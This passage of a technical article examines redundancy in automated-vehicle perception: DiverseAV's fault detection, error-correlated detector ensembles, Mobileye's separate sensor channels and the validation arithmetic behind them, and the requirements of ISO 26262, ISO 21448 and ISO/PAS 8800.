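| Arrangement | Share of alarms that concerned dangerous faults | Share of dangerous faults detected |
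|---|---|---|
| One copy, compared with its own previous output | 17% | 52% |
| Two copies on separate processors, same frames | 18% | 84% |
| DiverseAV | 87% | 87% |

DiverseAV needed twice the memory of a single copy but little extra computation, because each copy processed half the frames. It raised no alarms in fault-free runs, and the car stayed within 50 centimetres of its usual path. Jha and colleagues report that only 4 of 3,189 injected faults both escaped detection and caused a hazard. That is a smaller share than the 87 percent detection rate would suggest, mainly because most injected faults were harmless.

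Both copies in DiverseAV have the same weights, so a learned error becomes visible only if the network's output changes between neighbouring frames. If the network mistakes an overturned lorry for open road in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, and both copies will keep driving. The design relies on this similarity, since the monitor needs the copies' commands to match closely when the hardware is healthy. Jha and colleagues say the design isn't meant to catch learned errors or sensor faults.

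### Choosing networks by their measured errors

More recent studies rely less on differences in design and measure which combinations fail together. In coding experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, for example, mixing models helped voting much more than mixing prompt styles. In 2026, Nagao and Machida applied this approach to object detection, using CARLA to compare every pair and group of three from a set of detectors and camera views.

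Their coverage measure is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and it helps identify detectors that make up for each other's errors. Certainty is the share that all of them get right. The gap between coverage and certainty shows how much the voting rule matters. One rule reports every object that any detector finds, another reports only those found by at least half the detectors, and a third reports only those found by all of them. With two detectors, the first two rules are the same, because one detector is half.

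Nagao and Machida also use measurements on pairs of detectors to choose a third. This saves work, but such measurements do not determine how three detectors behave together. Suppose each of three detectors misses 10 of 100 objects, and every pair shares 4 of those misses. The 4 shared misses could be the same objects for every pair or different objects for each pair.

| | Same 4 objects for every pair | Different 4 for each pair |
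|---|---|---|
| Missed if one detection is enough | 4 | 0 |
| Missed if two detections are needed | 4 | 12 |

In the right-hand column, a majority vote misses more objects than any single detector does. The designer therefore has to test the whole group with the voting rule the car will use.

Nagao and Machida calculate the coverage figure by taking the share of errors in each image and averaging over the images. So a missed pedestrian in an image with no other objects lowers the figure 20 times as much as one in an image with 20 objects, although the danger may be the same.

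### The dispute over separate camera and radar-lidar channels

Many automated cars combine camera, radar and lidar data into one world model. Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems, argues for two separate models. One uses only camera data, the other only radar and lidar data, and each must contain everything the car needs to know about its surroundings. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) says the company ran separate development fleets to check that a car could drive with either one alone.

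Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the two channels to an iPhone and an Android phone in one pocket, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. According to the company's *True Redundancy*, keeping the channels separate cuts the driving data needed for validation from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands. The company also says that a car with two channels can keep driving safely if one fails.

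The arithmetic works if the channels fail independently. Suppose each fails in one hour out of 10,000. Both then fail in the same hour once in

10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million hours.

The company would need about 300 million hours without a joint failure to show directly, at 95 percent confidence, that joint failures are this rare. Showing that a single channel fails no more than once in 10,000 hours takes only 30,000 failure-free hours. These figures match the two ranges Mobileye gives. The multiplication is based on failures per one-hour block. If failures lasted only a second, independent channels would fail together much less often.

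The objection is that the channels are not independent. Heavy snow can cover a camera and scatter a lidar's laser, although it usually affects radar less. Both channels' training data may also lack the same rare scenes, or shared labels may teach both channels the same omissions. Mobileye also checks each world model against the same driving rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, so a wrong assumption in those rules could affect both. Similarly, the two phones in Shashua's comparison would both lose service if they shared a mobile network that failed.

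Even a small shared cause changes the result. The table applies the beta-factor model to the two channels.

| Share of each channel's failures with a common cause | Average time between joint failures | Chance of no joint failure in 30,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million hours | 99.97% |
| 1% | About 1 million hours | 97% |
| 10% | About 100,000 hours | 74% |

A company that drove both channels together for 30,000 hours would probably see no joint failures in any of these cases. That is enough driving to validate each channel separately, but far too little to show that the two fail independently.

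The company could drive long enough to expect six joint failures if the two channels fail independently. If it then observed no more than six, it could rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a joint failure rate more than twice the independent prediction. At the predicted rate of one joint failure per 100 million hours, this takes 600 million hours, longer than the direct test that the two channels were supposed to replace. Measuring the joint rate to within about 20 percent takes roughly 100 joint failures, or 10 billion hours at the same rate.

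Showing a weaker claim takes less driving. To show that no more than 1 percent of camera-channel failures coincide with a failure of the other channel, engineers need about 300 camera failures during which the other channel keeps working. At one camera failure per 10,000 hours, that would take about 3 million hours. They could get failures faster by driving mostly in bad weather, but the result would then apply mainly to bad weather.

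Gottschalk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from German accident statistics. In their most favourable case, showing that a perception system is safer than human drivers would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Labelling them would cost over a trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Two independent subsystems would reduce the total to 52 million frames, but a correlation of 0.01 between their errors would raise it to 37 billion.

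Their experiments used toy sensors, so the measured correlations don't apply to Mobileye's channels. The camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues compared are more realistic, and their misses had a correlation of 0.16 even within 10 metres of the car. Those detectors were much less reliable than a complete driving channel must be, so this figure doesn't establish whether Mobileye's channels fail independently, but it gives no reason to assume that they do without testing.

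Keeping channels separate also loses some information. A Mobileye article reproduced in the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* says that a camera-only car is much harder to build than one that combines all its sensors. Suppose two channels have independent noise, a distant pedestrian produces a signal twice as strong as the noise in each, and each channel reports an object only when its reading exceeds three times the noise. Each channel detects the pedestrian 16 percent of the time, and at least one does so 29 percent of the time. A system that first added the two readings, and set its threshold at three times the combined noise, would detect the pedestrian 43 percent of the time with half as many false detections.

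Separate channels are therefore easier to justify as a way to detect faults and keep driving after one than as a way to reduce testing. Tens of thousands of hours of testing can show that each channel is fairly reliable, but the much stronger claim about the pair's reliability depends on an assumption about how often both channels fail together, which that amount of testing can't verify.

### What the standards require

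ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. It requires a dependent failure analysis wherever a design relies on two elements being independent. Engineers look for common-cause failures, in which one event disables both elements, and cascading failures, in which one element makes the other fail. They then judge which of these are plausible and take measures against them. For two driving computers, the sources of such failures might include a shared power supply, clock, cooling system or compiler.

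This analysis also matters commercially, because ISO 26262 lets a manufacturer divide a strict safety requirement between two elements, and develop each to a less demanding level, only if the elements are sufficiently independent. Using two identical copies is not enough to meet that condition. The standard also limits random hardware failures. Jha and colleagues give the limit for a car's main chip, at the highest safety level, as fewer than 10 residual failures per billion hours.

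A network's failure to detect a pedestrian on healthy hardware falls under ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality. Engineers must identify the system's functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun. They also set criteria for acceptable risk, test known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones and monitor the system after release. If a car relies on two channels, the most important triggering conditions are those that affect both.

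ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts and extends both standards for AI in road vehicles. Developers must set safety requirements for the AI system and its datasets, and check that the data and labels are suitable. They must also analyse how AI errors could cause harm, and support their safety claims with a structured argument and evidence. If two networks share recordings or annotators, developers would therefore need to explain why flaws in the recordings or labels won't make both networks fail.

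None of the three documents sets a general numerical limit on the correlation between two networks' errors, so the manufacturer has to choose and justify one for its own design.
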